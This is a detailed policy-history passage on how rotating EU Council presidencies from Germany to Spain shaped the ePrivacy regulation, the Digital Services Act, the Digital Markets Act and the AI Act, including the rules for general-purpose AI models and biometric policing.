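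Germany, the largest member state, did no better on the ePrivacy file than Malta or Croatia, despite having far more officials. Its draft is the clearest example in this file of a new presidency changing the content, but the change did not last. On 5 January 2021, in the first week of its term, Portugal told delegations that a majority could not support the German draft. Portugal's first text, Council of the EU (2021), restored compatible processing, aligned more of the wording with the GDPR and reinstated several passages from the Finnish version. It also loosened some cookie rules for publishers and cut the time before the law would apply from 24 months to 12.

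The ambassadors approved a negotiating mandate on 10 February, five weeks after that first draft. The Council of the EU announced the mandate in *Confidentiality of electronic communications* (2021). Portugal was the ninth presidency to attempt an agreement, according to a report carried by Statewatch, a civil liberties organisation. The last adjustments concerned data retention and the exclusion of national security, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council gives green light to draft regulation on confidentiality of online*. Germany and Austria abstained, which was not enough to block the text.

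Portugal deserves credit for quickly recognising what other governments would accept and choosing a text that could pass, but it wrote little of that text. The compatible-processing rule dates from Austria's term and much of the rest from Finland's, and many governments had already said in the autumn that they wanted both. By 2021 the governments had also seen three different approaches to metadata fail, which probably left them tired and easier to persuade. Austria had proposed the compatible-processing rule as chair in 2018, but it abstained on the mandate that contained it. Its objections may have concerned other articles, and its governing coalition had changed in the meantime. Either way, the compromise text a government proposes as chair is an unreliable guide to what that government wants.

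### From mandate to withdrawal

After agreeing its mandate, the Council still had to negotiate with the Parliament, and the mandate had made those negotiations harder. The EDPB, the board of national data protection authorities, criticised the Council's position, especially its provisions on keeping data for law enforcement and national security. The Parliament had adopted a much stricter text in 2017 and had little reason to accept those provisions.

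The first trilogue took place on 20 May 2021, near the end of Portugal's term. The negotiators chose to begin with three chapters on easier subjects, such as caller identification, telephone directories and unwanted marketing. Officials met twice under Portugal and four times under Slovenia. By November, Slovenia had told the ambassadors in a note that the technical talks on even these chapters had probably gone as far as they could (Council of the EU, 2021). It asked for a more flexible mandate before a second trilogue on 18 November. The negotiators had not yet reached the chapter on metadata and cookies, which contained the main disputes.

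No later presidency secured an agreement. On 11 February 2025, four years after the mandate, the Commission listed the proposal among those it intended to withdraw. Reed Smith, a law firm, quotes the official reason: "No foreseeable agreement – no agreement is expected from the co-legislators." The Commission added that newer technology and other laws had made the text outdated. It approved the withdrawal on 16 July and published it on 6 October, according to the Council of the EU's *Withdrawal of Commission proposals* (2025). The 2002 directive stayed in force.

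The rotating presidency contributed to this failure but was not its main cause. Croatia and Germany moved the metadata rules in opposite directions within a year, and Portugal then returned to older wording, so delegations spent a good part of 2020 arguing about texts that were never adopted. A single chair might have saved that time, but it would still have faced governments with incompatible demands and a Parliament whose position was further from the Council's than most governments' positions were from one another. Nothing in the progress reports suggests that a presidency delayed the file on purpose, and the pandemic explains the only long pause in meetings.

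### The Digital Services Act and the question of who enforces it

The Commission proposed the Digital Services Act (DSA) and the Digital Markets Act (DMA) together on 15 December 2020, during the last weeks of Germany's presidency. The DSA sets rules for how online services handle illegal content, advertising and the risks their systems create. The DMA lists practices that a small group of very large companies, called gatekeepers, must follow or avoid so that rivals can compete. Portugal led the first reading of both proposals in early 2021. Slovenia secured general approaches on both on 25 November 2021, and France reached deals with the Parliament on the DMA on 24 March 2022 and on the DSA on 23 April.

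The DSA had an easier start than ePrivacy because governments mostly agreed on what platforms should do. Many of its heaviest duties would also fall on American companies, whereas the ePrivacy rules would have burdened telecoms operators and newspapers in every member state. Governments disagreed most over who would enforce the DSA.

Since 2000, EU law on online services had rested on the country-of-origin rule. A service answers mainly to the member state where it is legally based, and other member states can step in only under narrow conditions. The rule lets a small company sell across the EU without dealing with 27 regulators. It also meant that a few small countries supervised most of the largest platforms, because Google, Meta, Apple, Microsoft, TikTok and Twitter had their European headquarters in Ireland, and Amazon had its headquarters in Luxembourg.

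The GDPR contains a similar arrangement, which made Ireland's Data Protection Commission the lead authority for most of these companies. Privacy campaigners and several other national authorities complained that it was too slow and too lenient. In December 2020 it fined Twitter €450,000, its first fine for a large technology company in a cross-border case. In September 2021 it fined WhatsApp €225 million. It had proposed €30 million to €50 million, and the other authorities forced it to raise the amount. The Irish regulator answered that cross-border cases were complicated, that it had to consult all the other authorities, and that big companies fought every step in court. By the autumn of 2021, few governments wanted to depend on one national regulator again.

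Under the Commission's proposal for the Digital Services Act (DSA), a platform's home country would act first, even against "very large" platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The Commission could take over if the national authority failed to deal with a problem. France thought this too weak and at first wanted the countries where users live to have more power over foreign platforms. A French law of August 2021 had already imposed DSA-style duties on platforms that served the French public, wherever they had their headquarters. Ireland and several other smaller, mostly northern countries defended the country-of-origin rule.

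The Council's general approach settled the dispute by keeping the country-of-origin rule but giving the Commission the sole power to enforce the extra duties of very large platforms and search engines, such as assessing and reducing the risks that their services create. France had come to support this solution in the autumn and argued for it. Ireland could accept it because no other national regulator would gain authority over companies based in Dublin. Ireland would also avoid the most expensive cases. In the final law, the Commission and the home country share responsibility for enforcing the ordinary duties of the largest platforms, and the home country supervises all other services.

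The table shows where the main changes to the Commission's proposal first appeared.

| Change to the DSA proposal | Where it first appeared |
|---|---|
| Commission alone enforces the extra duties of the largest platforms | Council's general approach, with French backing |
| Search engines explicitly covered | Council's general approach |
| All hosting services must report suspected serious crimes | Council's general approach |
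| No advertising to children based on profiling | Parliament's position, January 2022 |
| No advertising based on sensitive data, such as religion or sexuality | Parliament's position, January 2022 |
| Ban on manipulative design across online platforms | Parliament's position, January 2022 |
| Annual fee on the largest platforms to pay for supervision | Commission, during the trilogues |
| Special measures in a crisis, for up to three months | Trilogues, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine |

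Slovenia, which held the presidency when the Council adopted its position, had no strong national interest in how the rules would be enforced. Its contribution was to get both texts through the Council in five months while also starting work on the AI Act and producing the first compromise texts. The shift to Commission supervision came from other governments, above all France, and met a need that most of them already felt. A different presidency would probably have reached a similar result.

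The advertising rules came from the Parliament, and the Council accepted them in softened form. The crisis measures are the most likely to reflect the French presidency's influence, because neither the Council's general approach nor the Parliament's position contained them. Even so, the presidency's role is uncertain, because the Commission had a strong interest in a new power that it would itself use, and the war in Ukraine had changed what all the negotiators thought urgent.

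The DMA followed a similar pattern with less argument. From the start, the Commission was to be the sole enforcer. Germany, France and the Netherlands, in a joint paper of May 2021, asked for a larger role for national competition authorities. The Council's general approach let those authorities open investigations and pass their findings to the Commission, which keeps the final decision. The Parliament added web browsers and virtual assistants to the services covered and secured a duty for the largest messaging apps to work with smaller ones. The Commission and the Council wanted the market-value threshold for gatekeepers to be €65 billion, the Parliament wanted €80 billion, and the law sets it at €75 billion.

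### Did France's election show in the result?

France's presidential election fell in the middle of its Council presidency, with a first round on 10 April 2022 and a run-off on 24 April. President Emmanuel Macron had made regulating large technology companies a priority of the Council term, so the government had a strong reason to want results before the vote.

Trilogues on the DMA began on 11 January 2022 and ended 17 days before the first round of the French presidential election. Trilogues on the DSA began on 31 January and ended at about two in the morning on 23 April, the day before the run-off, after a session of some 16 hours. They took less than 12 weeks, which is fast for a law of that size. The timing is what one would expect from Häge's idea of scheduling power.

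The electoral benefit was probably small, however. French law ends official campaigning at midnight on the Friday before a vote, so the DSA deal came about two hours too late for Macron to campaign on it. The presidency also had a deadline unrelated to the election, because Czechia would take over on 1 July. Ministers who lost their posts in a post-election reshuffle would have been unable to finish the negotiations. The Parliament's negotiators and the Commission wanted a quick deal too. Without the election, the Council and Parliament would most likely still have agreed the DSA under the French presidency, perhaps a few weeks later.

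The Digital Services Act (DSA) reflects French preferences on content, but most of these entered the text before France took over the presidency. Commission supervision was already in the Slovenian presidency's text, and France had argued for it as an ordinary member state. France had first wanted stronger powers for users' own countries, but it never got them, even during its own six-month presidency. Thierry Breton, a former French finance minister, was the commissioner in charge of the DSA, so anything that looks like the French presidency's influence could just as well have come through the Commission.

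The Council formally adopted the DMA on 18 July 2022 and the DSA on 4 October, both under the Czech presidency, which had no part in negotiating either deal.

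## 2021 to 2022: how Slovenia, France and Czechia wrote the Council's version of the AI Act

The Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021, more than halfway through Portugal's presidency. The proposal sorted AI by risk. Article 5 banned a few practices, such as "social scoring", in which a public authority rates people by their behaviour and may then treat them worse in unrelated situations. Article 6 defined high-risk systems. Before selling such a system, its maker would have to manage risks, check the data, write technical documentation and allow for human oversight. Some high-risk systems were safety components of products that EU law already regulated. Annex III listed the rest by use, in areas such as hiring, education and policing.

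A system's intended purpose therefore decided which rules applied to it. This works for software built to screen job applicants but is awkward for a model that can write a poem or rank CVs depending on the prompt. The proposal had no specific provision for such general-purpose AI.

Portugal opened the discussions in the telecommunications working party and left the drafting to its successors. In October 2021, Slovenia asked the other governments for written comments on the first 29 articles, and 18 replied. The Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) sets out the comments of 17 of them side by side. These include France and Czechia, so their views from before they held the presidency are on record. The Council removed some entries from the public version, so any count of the governments supporting a position is a minimum.

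### Slovenia's partial text

Slovenia wanted the Council to agree its position by the end of 2021, according to *How EU Council pandemic-trio-presidency fosters artificial intelligence* (Pató, 2021). The presidency held eight working-party meetings and several workshops on the Act, but its compromise text of 29 November covered only three annexes and the first seven of the 85 articles. The Netherlands wrote that thoroughness should come before speed.

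The first big change was to the definition of AI. The Commission had defined an AI system as software that used any technique listed in Annex I and produced outputs such as predictions or decisions. The list included statistical methods, and at least ten governments complained that the definition would cover ordinary software. Portugal called it "absurdly vague". Slovenia rewrote Article 3(1) to require that a system work out how to reach its goals "by learning, reasoning or modelling", and kept a revised list of techniques.

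It also added national security to the exclusion in Article 2(3), which in the Commission's version covered only military systems. At least nine governments, including France and Czechia, had asked for this. Malta, by contrast, wanted the law to cover even military AI. A new exclusion for research and development also met several requests and remains in the 2024 law.

The changes to the bans had less visible support. Article 5(1)(c) now prohibited social scoring by private companies as well as public authorities. In the published comments, only Slovakia and Austria clearly asked for this, while Czechia worried that the clause was already vague enough to catch businesses that legitimately distinguish between customers. The EU's data protection authorities had also called for a complete ban that June. Slovenia also adopted Austria's idea of extending the ban on exploiting vulnerable people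 to those made vulnerable by their social or economic situation. Both changes are in the 2024 law.

Slovenia added insurance, digital infrastructure and pollution control to Annex III, the list of high-risk uses. It removed the entry for crime analytics (police use of AI to search large data sets), which Sweden and Malta had both described as a burden on police forces. The Council circulated the text with a summary in which Slovenia attributed its changes to the written comments and earlier discussions.

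Slovenia's published position explains very little of this. Its minister for public administration, Boštjan Koritnik, spoke of a risk-based approach, equal obligations across the EU and rules that help innovation, goals that almost any government could have agreed with.

The most original provision was a new Article 52a on general-purpose AI. Selling or using such a system would not by itself create any duty under the law. Another company that gave the system a regulated purpose would count as the provider and carry the obligations. The accompanying recital, quoted in Open Future's *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope* (2021), gave image and speech recognition, question answering and translation as examples, and also applied the rule to open-source systems.

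Several governments had raised related problems. Portugal feared that the law would treat researchers who upload models to public repositories as regulated companies. Finland pointed out that the same image-recognition component could be used in a car's safety system or to identify ethnic minorities. Spain wanted clearer responsibilities where one developer builds on another's AI. None of these comments proposed a general exemption, so Slovenia, possibly with help from the Council's permanent staff, turned these separate concerns into a rule.

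According to the Brussels Privacy Hub's *How the EU Council is rewriting the AI Act*, the Council's version excluded general-purpose systems from the law's scope. A small firm that built a recruitment tool on someone else's model would therefore have to vouch for training data it had never seen, while the model's developer would have no obligations to the firm.

### France and the first duties for general-purpose AI

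France, which was finishing the Digital Services Act at the same time, redrafted nearly everything from Article 8 to Article 85. On 13 May 2022 it added another text, the Council of the EU's *Proposition de Règlement du Parlement européen et du Conseil* (2022), which replaced Article 52a with a new Title IA containing three articles on general-purpose AI.

A new Article 3(1b) defined a general-purpose system as one that its provider intended to perform "generally applicable functions", such as translation or generating video, and that could be used in many contexts. Article 4a applied the new rules even if the provider sold only a pre-trained model that the customer would fine-tune (train further for a particular task).

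Article 4b contained the duties. If a general-purpose system might serve as a high-risk system, or as part of one, its provider would have to meet many of the ordinary high-risk requirements:

- risk management (Article 9)
- data quality (Article 10)
- technical documentation (Article 11), which it had to keep for ten years
- clear instructions for use (parts of Article 13)
- accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15)

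The provider would not have to meet the requirements on automatic logs or human oversight, which depend more on how people use the system. It would check its own compliance, with no outside assessor. It would also have to give companies building on its system the information they needed to comply, subject to trade secret protection.

Under Article 4c, the duties did not apply if the provider explicitly excluded all high-risk uses in its instructions. The exclusion had to be in good faith, and the provider had to act if it found "statistically significant trends of market misuse". Still, a large developer could have avoided most of Title IA with a sentence in its manual, provided it had no good reason to expect misuse. Small and medium-sized companies were exempt altogether.

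France said it wanted to divide responsibility fairly between the makers of general-purpose systems and the companies that use them. It probably also had an economic motive, since most of the leading developers were American and many of the firms building on their systems were European. Nothing France wrote in October 2021 about security, policing or high-risk uses points towards Title IA. In late 2023, when it no longer held the presidency, France resisted binding rules on the most capable models.

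In its 2021 comments, France proposed that an AI system on the Annex III list should count as high-risk only if it actually posed a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. It left this condition out of the text it handed to Czechia in June 2022.

### Czechia's menu of options

On 17 June 2022, before Czechia's term began, the Council's staff circulated the Czech *Presidency options paper for the policy orientation debate* (Council of the EU, 2022) for the first working-party meeting Czechia would chair. The paper listed several possible solutions for each of four unresolved issues: the definition of AI, the classification of high-risk systems, enforcement and national security. Delegations were to state their preferences on 5 July, so that Czechia could redraft the text that month and collect written comments by 2 September. Czechia aimed for a general approach in December.

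A list of options like this helps the chair find a majority efficiently and gives it some control over what that majority can choose. For example, all four options on national security kept the exclusion, and the list did not include general-purpose AI.

The paper reported that a "large number" of member states still found the definition of AI too broad. Its options ranged from returning to the Commission's text to covering only machine learning, which was close to what Estonia had wanted. The Council chose a middle option, which *Council's Common Position on Artificial Intelligence Act* (Pingen, 2023) describes as covering machine learning and logic- and knowledge-based approaches. The Council dropped statistical methods as a separate category, as Czechia and Poland had asked in 2021.

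The 2024 law kept the narrower scope that most governments wanted, but in different words. Its definition of AI dropped the Council's limit to two families of techniques, which now appear only in a recital, as examples. The definition instead describes a machine-based system that operates with some autonomy and "infers" how to produce its outputs. This is closer to the OECD definition that Portugal had quoted as a possible model in 2021.

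The French text had no filter for high-risk systems, and Czechia's draft of July 2022 added one. According to Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, Czech Presidency of EU Council wants to review European Commission's*, the filter depended on whether a system's output was "purely accessory" to a human decision. Software that only sorted files for a caseworker, without effectively deciding the case, could escape the high-risk rules.

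On this point, Czechia's work as chair matched its national position. In 2021 it had argued that a listed system should be high-risk only where the danger was "really high", and France, Denmark and Poland had made similar points. The 2024 law keeps a filter in Article 6(3), with a more detailed test and a rule that a listed system that profiles people is always high-risk.

Czechia also shortened Annex III, the list of high-risk uses. Biometric Update's *Czech presidency hopes to shape AI Act, delist biometric categorization as high-risk* reports that the July draft removed pollution control, which Slovenia had added eight months before, and biometric categorisation, which sorts people into groups by their physical features. The final law restored biometric categorisation but not pollution control. After some governments complained that the list could only grow, Czechia also let the Commission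 remove uses from it, and the 2024 law includes that power.

According to the options paper, a "vast majority" strongly supported an explicit exclusion for national security, so Czechia had to decide how wide to make it. Slovenia's and France's versions excluded AI used "exclusively" for military or security purposes. Czechia had objected to that word in 2021 because few systems have only one use, and Sweden had objected for the same reason.

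According to Biometric Update, the July draft excluded military, defence and security work "regardless of the type of entity" doing it. Denmark and Sweden had proposed almost the same rule in their comments. Sweden took its version from the Council's 2021 mandate on the ePrivacy regulation, and Czechia cited the same passage, so the security clause was reused even though that regulation was abandoned. The 2024 law keeps the phrase about the type of entity but restores the word "exclusively", which Czechia and Sweden had most wanted to leave out.

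The Commission proposed banning police from identifying people in public places by live facial recognition and similar methods, with three exceptions: searching for crime victims, preventing an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and finding suspects in serious cases. Czechia's 2021 comments were among the most permissive. It wanted to add searches for witnesses and for convicted offenders on the run, to drop the word "imminent", and to allow live identification to prevent crime in places such as airports. Spain and Sweden also asked for new exceptions. Austria, Belgium and Slovakia were more worried about surveillance, and Slovakia suggested temporarily halting all such use by police.

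Slovenia had already widened the exceptions slightly. The general approach then let police use live identification to find people who had yet to serve a sentence, and the 2024 law permits this too. This change matches one of Czechia's requests, though other governments may have wanted it as well. The final law still requires a threat to life to be imminent, and it has no exception for airports. Outside the ban, the general approach gave police more flexibility in using high-risk systems, as Roccia notes in *A view from Brussels*. This suited Czechia, but it also suited interior ministries in much of the EU.

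Some governments feared that national authorities would lack the expertise to supervise AI. In an options paper, Czechia listed a limited enforcement role for the Commission as one option, weaker than the role it was about to get under the Digital Services Act, and warned about the cost. The Council kept national authorities in charge and strengthened the AI Board, on which the member states sit. The 2024 law puts the Commission in charge of supervising general-purpose models, which the options paper had not discussed.

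### General-purpose AI moves to a later decision

Czechia's draft of 23 September 2022 kept France's Title IA, but the high-risk requirements would no longer apply directly. The Commission would first have to adopt implementing acts, which specify how a law applies in practice. Before doing so, it would carry out a detailed impact assessment and consider technical feasibility, according to Open Future's *New Czech presidency compromise proposal* (2022).

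National officials normally vote on implementing acts in a committee, so governments would have kept some control. This made the acts useful to a presidency that needed a deal. Czechia used them for the "purely accessory" test and, as JD Supra reports, for updating what counts as AI, so it could postpone both technical arguments without asking any government to give up its position.

The postponement also fits Czechia's position before the Commission's proposal. In a paper summarised by the Czech Academy of Sciences, its government said the EU should avoid "initial overregulation" and rely on self-regulation and best practice. The 2021 comments cannot show how many other governments agreed, because they predate Title IA. The *U.S. Non-Paper regarding the September 2022 Revisions* (2022), which comments on the Czech draft, came after the change and so cannot have caused it, although American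 officials may have raised the same concerns earlier.

Ambassadors agreed the text on 18 November 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November, and ministers adopted the text as the general approach on 6 December. Open Future's *The Council adopts common position on the AI Act* confirms that the general-purpose provisions did not change after September.

| Text | Provision | Who carries the duties | What the maker of a general-purpose system must do |
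|---|---|---|---|
| Commission, April 2021 | None | The provider of a system with a regulated purpose | Nothing specific |
| Slovenia, November 2021 | Article 52a | The company that gives the system a regulated purpose | Nothing, unless it does so itself |
| France, May 2022 | Title IA, Articles 4a to 4c | The maker, if high-risk use is possible | Meet many high-risk requirements and help companies that build on the system; exemptions for smaller firms and for makers that exclude high-risk uses |
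| Czechia, September 2022, and general approach, December 2022 | Title IA | The maker, if high-risk use is possible | Meet requirements that the Commission will specify later |
| Law of 2024 | Chapter V, Articles 51 to 56 | The provider of the model | Write documentation, inform companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and summarise the training content; extra duties for models with systemic risk |

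In the French and Czech texts, duties depended on whether a system might be used for a high-risk purpose. Under the 2024 law, shown in the last row, every provider of a general-purpose model has some duties, according to the European Commission. Providers whose models pose systemic risk must also evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and secure the models against attack. The Brussels think tank CERRE (2025) attributes this separate regime to the arrival of models such as ChatGPT during the legislative process. The regime uses the amount of computing power used in training as a threshold, which none of the three presidencies had proposed.

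Parts of the earlier drafts reached the final law. Article 25 treats a company as the provider if it turns a general-purpose system into a high-risk one, which was the core of Slovenia's Article 52a. Article 53 requires model providers to inform the companies that build on their models, while protecting trade secrets, much as France's draft did. The Parliament and the Council dropped the implementing act in the Czech draft because they wrote the main duties into the law themselves.

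### How far the chairs decided

On most points, the chairs wrote down what other governments had already requested. The clearest cases are the definition of AI and the security exclusion, where the requests were in writing before Slovenia produced its first draft. France and Czechia also held back their own more unusual proposals while they were chairing. France did not add its risk filter to its drafts. Czechia had doubted in 2021 that one law should cover all sectors, and had proposed deleting the entire high-risk title unless the Commission could prove it was necessary, but as chair it only trimmed the title.

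Czechia may still have influenced the text. It wanted a narrower, lighter law, but so did most of the Council, and by Kleine's objection a presidency's influence is hardest to detect when most other governments share its aims. The law firm Wilson Sonsini's *Council of the EU Proposes Amendments to Draft AI Act* (2022) found the general approach broadly more business-friendly than the Commission's proposal. A chair with stricter views might have produced a somewhat stricter text, but it would have faced the same ten or more governments complaining about the definition.

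The presidencies seem to have mattered most on general-purpose AI. In ten months, the Council's text went from exempting it under Slovenia, to imposing direct duties under France, to postponing those duties under Czechia. Few governments probably had a firm view, which gave each presidency more room than usual to shape the text. It is also possible that the majority changed its mind twice, because image and text generators improved quickly during 2022 and officials were learning about them as they negotiated.

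The chairs' use of that latitude is harder to connect to national interest. The Czech postponement resembles an earlier Czech position, but Slovenia's exemption and France's duties have no obvious source in what either government had published. Each provision may simply have been the chair's best attempt at a workable rule. Their effect was also largely temporary, since the Parliament and the next presidencies reworked them within a year.

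The Council later recorded that the general approach was unanimous, although a qualified majority would have been enough. The unanimity suggests that the presidency sought agreement, but it overstates how satisfied governments were. Germany attached a statement that supported the text but asked for improvements in the negotiations with the Parliament. Governments could accept an unfinished rule on general-purpose AI in December 2022 partly because they expected another chance to change it.

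## 2023 to 2024: Sweden, Spain, Belgium and the rules for general-purpose models

When Sweden took over the presidency in January 2023, the Council had agreed its position on the AI Act, but negotiations could not begin because the Parliament had not settled its own. Members of the Parliament spent the spring working out how the law should treat the models behind ChatGPT, and adopted their position on 14 June 2023.

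The European Parliament's main addition on this subject was Article 28b. *AI Act at risk* (2023), by the law firm Taylor Wessing, explains that the article introduced the term "foundation model" and imposed duties on developers of these models regardless of risk category. A foundation model is a large model, trained on broad data, that other companies can adapt to many purposes. The Council's 2022 text had covered only systems that might be put to a high-risk use.

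The first trilogue took place on the day of the Parliament's vote, according to the Council of the EU's *Preparation for the trilogue* (2023), a note that Spain later sent to the ambassadors. The three institutions set out their priorities and told their officials to start work on the whole text. Sweden had opened the talks about as early as possible, but its presidency had only 16 days left, so the bargaining fell to Spain.

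### Spain's first months

On 26 May, five weeks before its term began, Spain told the other governments that AI would be its top priority. Agence Europe quotes its promise to make its "best effort" on a text that would protect fundamental rights without undermining innovation, an aim about as general as Slovenia's had been. Spain also had some national prestige at stake. Linklaters' *Spanish EU presidency and the AI Act* points out that Spain had set up the EU's first AI supervisory agency and was preparing a regulatory sandbox, a scheme in which companies test AI under an authority's supervision. Spain also had a general election on 23 July, three weeks into its term.

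At its first working-party meeting on AI, on 5 July, Spain asked the other governments how far they would move towards the Parliament's position on three points. Agence Europe's *AI Act, Presidency of EU Council sounds out Member States* lists the definition of AI, the test for high-risk systems, and the Parliament's proposal that users of high-risk systems assess the effects on fundamental rights. On the definition, governments could move closer to the Parliament's wording, keep their own, or wait for new guidance from the OECD, whose definition the Parliament had followed.

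Spain went back to the ambassadors for a revised mandate in July, September and October. Negotiators settled most of the chapter on support for innovation at the second trilogue, on 18 July. They failed to agree on the test for high-risk systems at the third, in Strasbourg on 2 and 3 October, but agreed on it at the fourth, on 24 October. The hardest subjects were still open after that meeting: foundation models, who would supervise them, the list of banned practices, and how the police could use AI.

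### The tiered approach

In a note to the ambassadors that the Council of the EU circulated on 17 October, Spain suggested adding rules for foundation models that depended on the model itself, not only on its use. The rules would be stricter for the most capable models.

Every developer of a foundation model would document the model and its training, evaluate it with standard tests, and give the companies building on it the information they needed. "Very capable" models would also undergo regular red-teaming, in which outside testers vetted by a new AI Office try to make a model misbehave. Independent auditors would check that the developer complied. Similar testing would apply to general-purpose systems in wide use, which Spain provisionally defined as those with 10,000 registered business users or 45 million registered end users. As a last resort, the AI Office could suspend a model.

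These options were stricter in several respects than the law that followed. They did not yet include a figure to define "very capable". The note proposed a threshold based on the computing power used in training, set to match the best models expected in 2024 and 2025, but described the research behind such a measure as very recent and limited to language models.

The Spanish presidency described the options as prepared "at technical level", so Commission officials or the Council's permanent staff may have written as much of them as Spain did. Spain had not asked for tiers in its 2021 comments on the AI Act.

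### Three governments ask for codes of conduct

By early November, several governments, including France and Germany, were arguing that the law should regulate AI systems according to their risk and should not regulate the underlying models. Agence Europe's *AI Act, co-legislators attempt to reach agreement on foundation models* also reports that Spain had proposed dropping the exemptions for open-source models, whose code is freely available. In the second week of the month, a technical meeting ended early after France and Germany asked for the whole approach to be withdrawn. In the International Association of Privacy Professionals' *After unexpected roadblock, AI Act negotiations move forward under pressure*, Kai Zenner, an adviser to a German member of the Parliament, said that when he left the room he would have given the law a "0% or 10% chance".

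Germany, France and Italy then set out their position in a joint paper, which reached the press between 18 and 20 November. They asked for "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" for foundation models. Companies would have to commit to a code but would at first face no penalties for breaking it, according to Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for ‘mandatory self-regulation’ for foundation models* (2023). The three countries argued that the AI Act should regulate the application of AI and not the technology, as Verdict quotes the paper. They also did not want to introduce "untested norms", according to Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023).

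The economic reason was at least as strong. France had Mistral AI and Germany had Aleph Alpha, young companies that their governments hoped would compete with OpenAI and Google. Italy had no comparable developer. France's position also seemed inconsistent with its earlier work, because it had drafted the first direct duties for general-purpose AI while chairing the Council in May 2022.

The argument about use had some merit, since the same model can be harmless in one use and risky in another. But smaller companies would again have been responsible for models they had not built, and the Parliament's negotiators thought it unacceptable to exempt the most powerful AI at those companies' expense. A group of AI experts gave the German government a similar warning in a letter on 28 November.

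Under the voting rule, the three largest states could block the law if just one other government, of any size, voted against it or abstained. Spain therefore needed the support of all 23 other governments to override them. Fortune (2023) reported that other member states wanted rules for foundation models, but Spain could hardly count on all of them, particularly with Austria unhappy about other parts of the text.

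### How Spain got a new mandate

The Commission tried to break the deadlock with a compromise text on 19 November. It kept the tiers, replaced "foundation models" with "general-purpose AI models", and relied on codes of practice for the models with the greatest risks. This gave the three governments the codes they wanted and the Parliament some legal duties to back them up. A technical meeting on 27 November still ended without progress on the subject, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock*.

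The next day Spain sent the ambassadors a draft mandate along the same lines. In the note, published by the Council of the EU, Spain assured them that the text contained "only very limited obligations". The draft dropped much of the October plan, including vetted outside testers, independent audits and a separate tier for widely used systems. Developers could show compliance by following a code of practice approved by the Commission, or by other adequate means. The extra duties would start from a high threshold of 10^26 operations of training compute, or from 10,000 registered business users.

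Spain also offered governments a larger role. The AI Office would be part of the Commission, but the member states' AI Board would advise on how to enforce the rules for general-purpose models. Spain asked whether governments could accept an exemption for open-source models without systemic risk, after proposing the opposite a few weeks earlier.

General-purpose models were one of twelve subjects on which Spain needed instructions before the next trilogue. It had consulted the other delegations between 9 and 23 November, in working party meetings and through written questionnaires. It then split the subjects between two meetings of the ambassadors, who granted the revised mandate on 29 November and 1 December. There is no public record of what France, Germany and Italy said at these meetings. They may have accepted the text because it gave them most of what they wanted. They also knew that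 they would see any deal with the Parliament before it became law, so agreeing to a mandate carried little risk.

Some governments still doubted that the next trilogue could finish the law. Carme Artigas, Spain's secretary of state for digitalisation and AI, told ministers on 5 December that the Council had "enough flexibility" to deal with the Parliament, according to Eunews' *Spanish presidency wants to close the European AI Act trilogues today* (2023).

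### The talks of 6 to 8 December

The fifth trilogue began at three in the afternoon on Wednesday 6 December, and its first session lasted 22 hours. By early Thursday the negotiators had provisional terms on general-purpose models but then stalled over police use of AI, according to IAPP's *Fate of EU AI Act faces critical moment in trilogue negotiations*. After a break they met again on Friday and reached a deal that night, after more than 36 hours of talks.

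The terms on models were close to the Commission's November text, according to Agence Europe's *After more than 32 hours of discussions*. Policing took longer to settle because the Parliament and the governments were further apart and neither had much room to compromise. The Parliament had voted to ban live facial recognition in public places without exceptions. Governments considered such tools essential for their police, and Spain had told the ambassadors in November that it knew of their "very limited flexibilities".

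The table compares what the Parliament asked for on biometrics and policing with the agreement as Belgium later explained it to ambassadors in the Council of the EU's *Analysis of the final compromise text with a view to agreement* (2024).

| Practice | Parliament's position | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Live biometric identification by police in public places | Ban without exceptions | Ban with listed exceptions, plus monitoring and limited reporting |
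| Identification from recordings | Only with a judge's authorisation, for a targeted search linked to a specific offence | High-risk use; police need authorisation, which can follow within 48 hours |
| Emotion recognition | Ban in policing, border control, workplaces and education | Ban in workplaces and education, except for medical or safety reasons |
| Sorting people by biometric data | Ban where it relies on protected characteristics | Narrow ban covering certain beliefs and characteristics; other uses are high-risk |
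| Untargeted collection of facial images for databases | Ban | Ban |
| Predicting whether an individual will offend | Ban | Ban only if the prediction rests solely on profiling or personality traits |

Nearly every entry in the right-hand column was already in the Council's revised mandate. Before the trilogue began, Spain had offered the Parliament the bans on collecting facial images and on emotion recognition at work and in schools, as well as the two narrow bans on sorting and prediction. The Council therefore changed its position very little on these points during the two days of argument.

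Two compromises in the policing chapter are on record. The governments kept nearly all their exceptions for law enforcement, and in return accepted supervision of high-risk AI in policing by data protection authorities or bodies subject to comparable conditions. To keep an emergency procedure that lets police start using a high-risk system before it has passed its checks, they also restored the Commission's power to review authorisations under that procedure, which the Council had deleted in 2022.

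No published document describes a trade in which the Parliament got binding rules on models and the governments got their way on facial recognition, though the result resembles one. The threshold for the strictest tier ended up ten times lower than in the Council's mandate, and the Parliament gave up its outright ban. Negotiators provisionally settled the models chapter a day before the policing one. Because a trilogue deal has to be agreed as a whole, either side could still have reopened the models chapter until Friday night, so the two chapters probably influenced each other without anyone trading one clause for the other.

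The Parliament won some concessions on other points. In 2022 the Council wanted no fundamental rights assessment, but the law includes a light version for public bodies, private companies providing public services, and banks and insurers using certain high-risk systems. The top fine, for using banned AI, rose from 6.5% of annual turnover in the Council's mandate to 7%. Most other fines ended slightly below the Council's figures.

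### Two tiers of duties

The first tier of duties applies to every general-purpose model and covers documentation, copyright and training content. Providers must show the technical documentation to the AI Office or national authorities on request and publish a summary of the training content. The second tier adds evaluation, risk reduction, cybersecurity and incident reporting for models with systemic risk. Spain's draft of 28 November defined systemic risk as the potential for serious harm to products, capital, services or society as a whole, including risks to national security and public health. Open-source models are exempt from many of the first-tier duties unless they pose systemic risk. Open Future's *Final compromise language on GPAI systems and open source emerges* (2023) reported this exemption on the second day of the talks.

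Codes of practice remained the main way to show compliance, but they differ greatly from what the three governments had asked for in November. The law itself sets the duties, and the Commission can replace an inadequate code with common rules of its own. Providers of general-purpose models face the same fines as makers of high-risk systems, although the Commission cannot fine the model providers in the first year after the rules apply.

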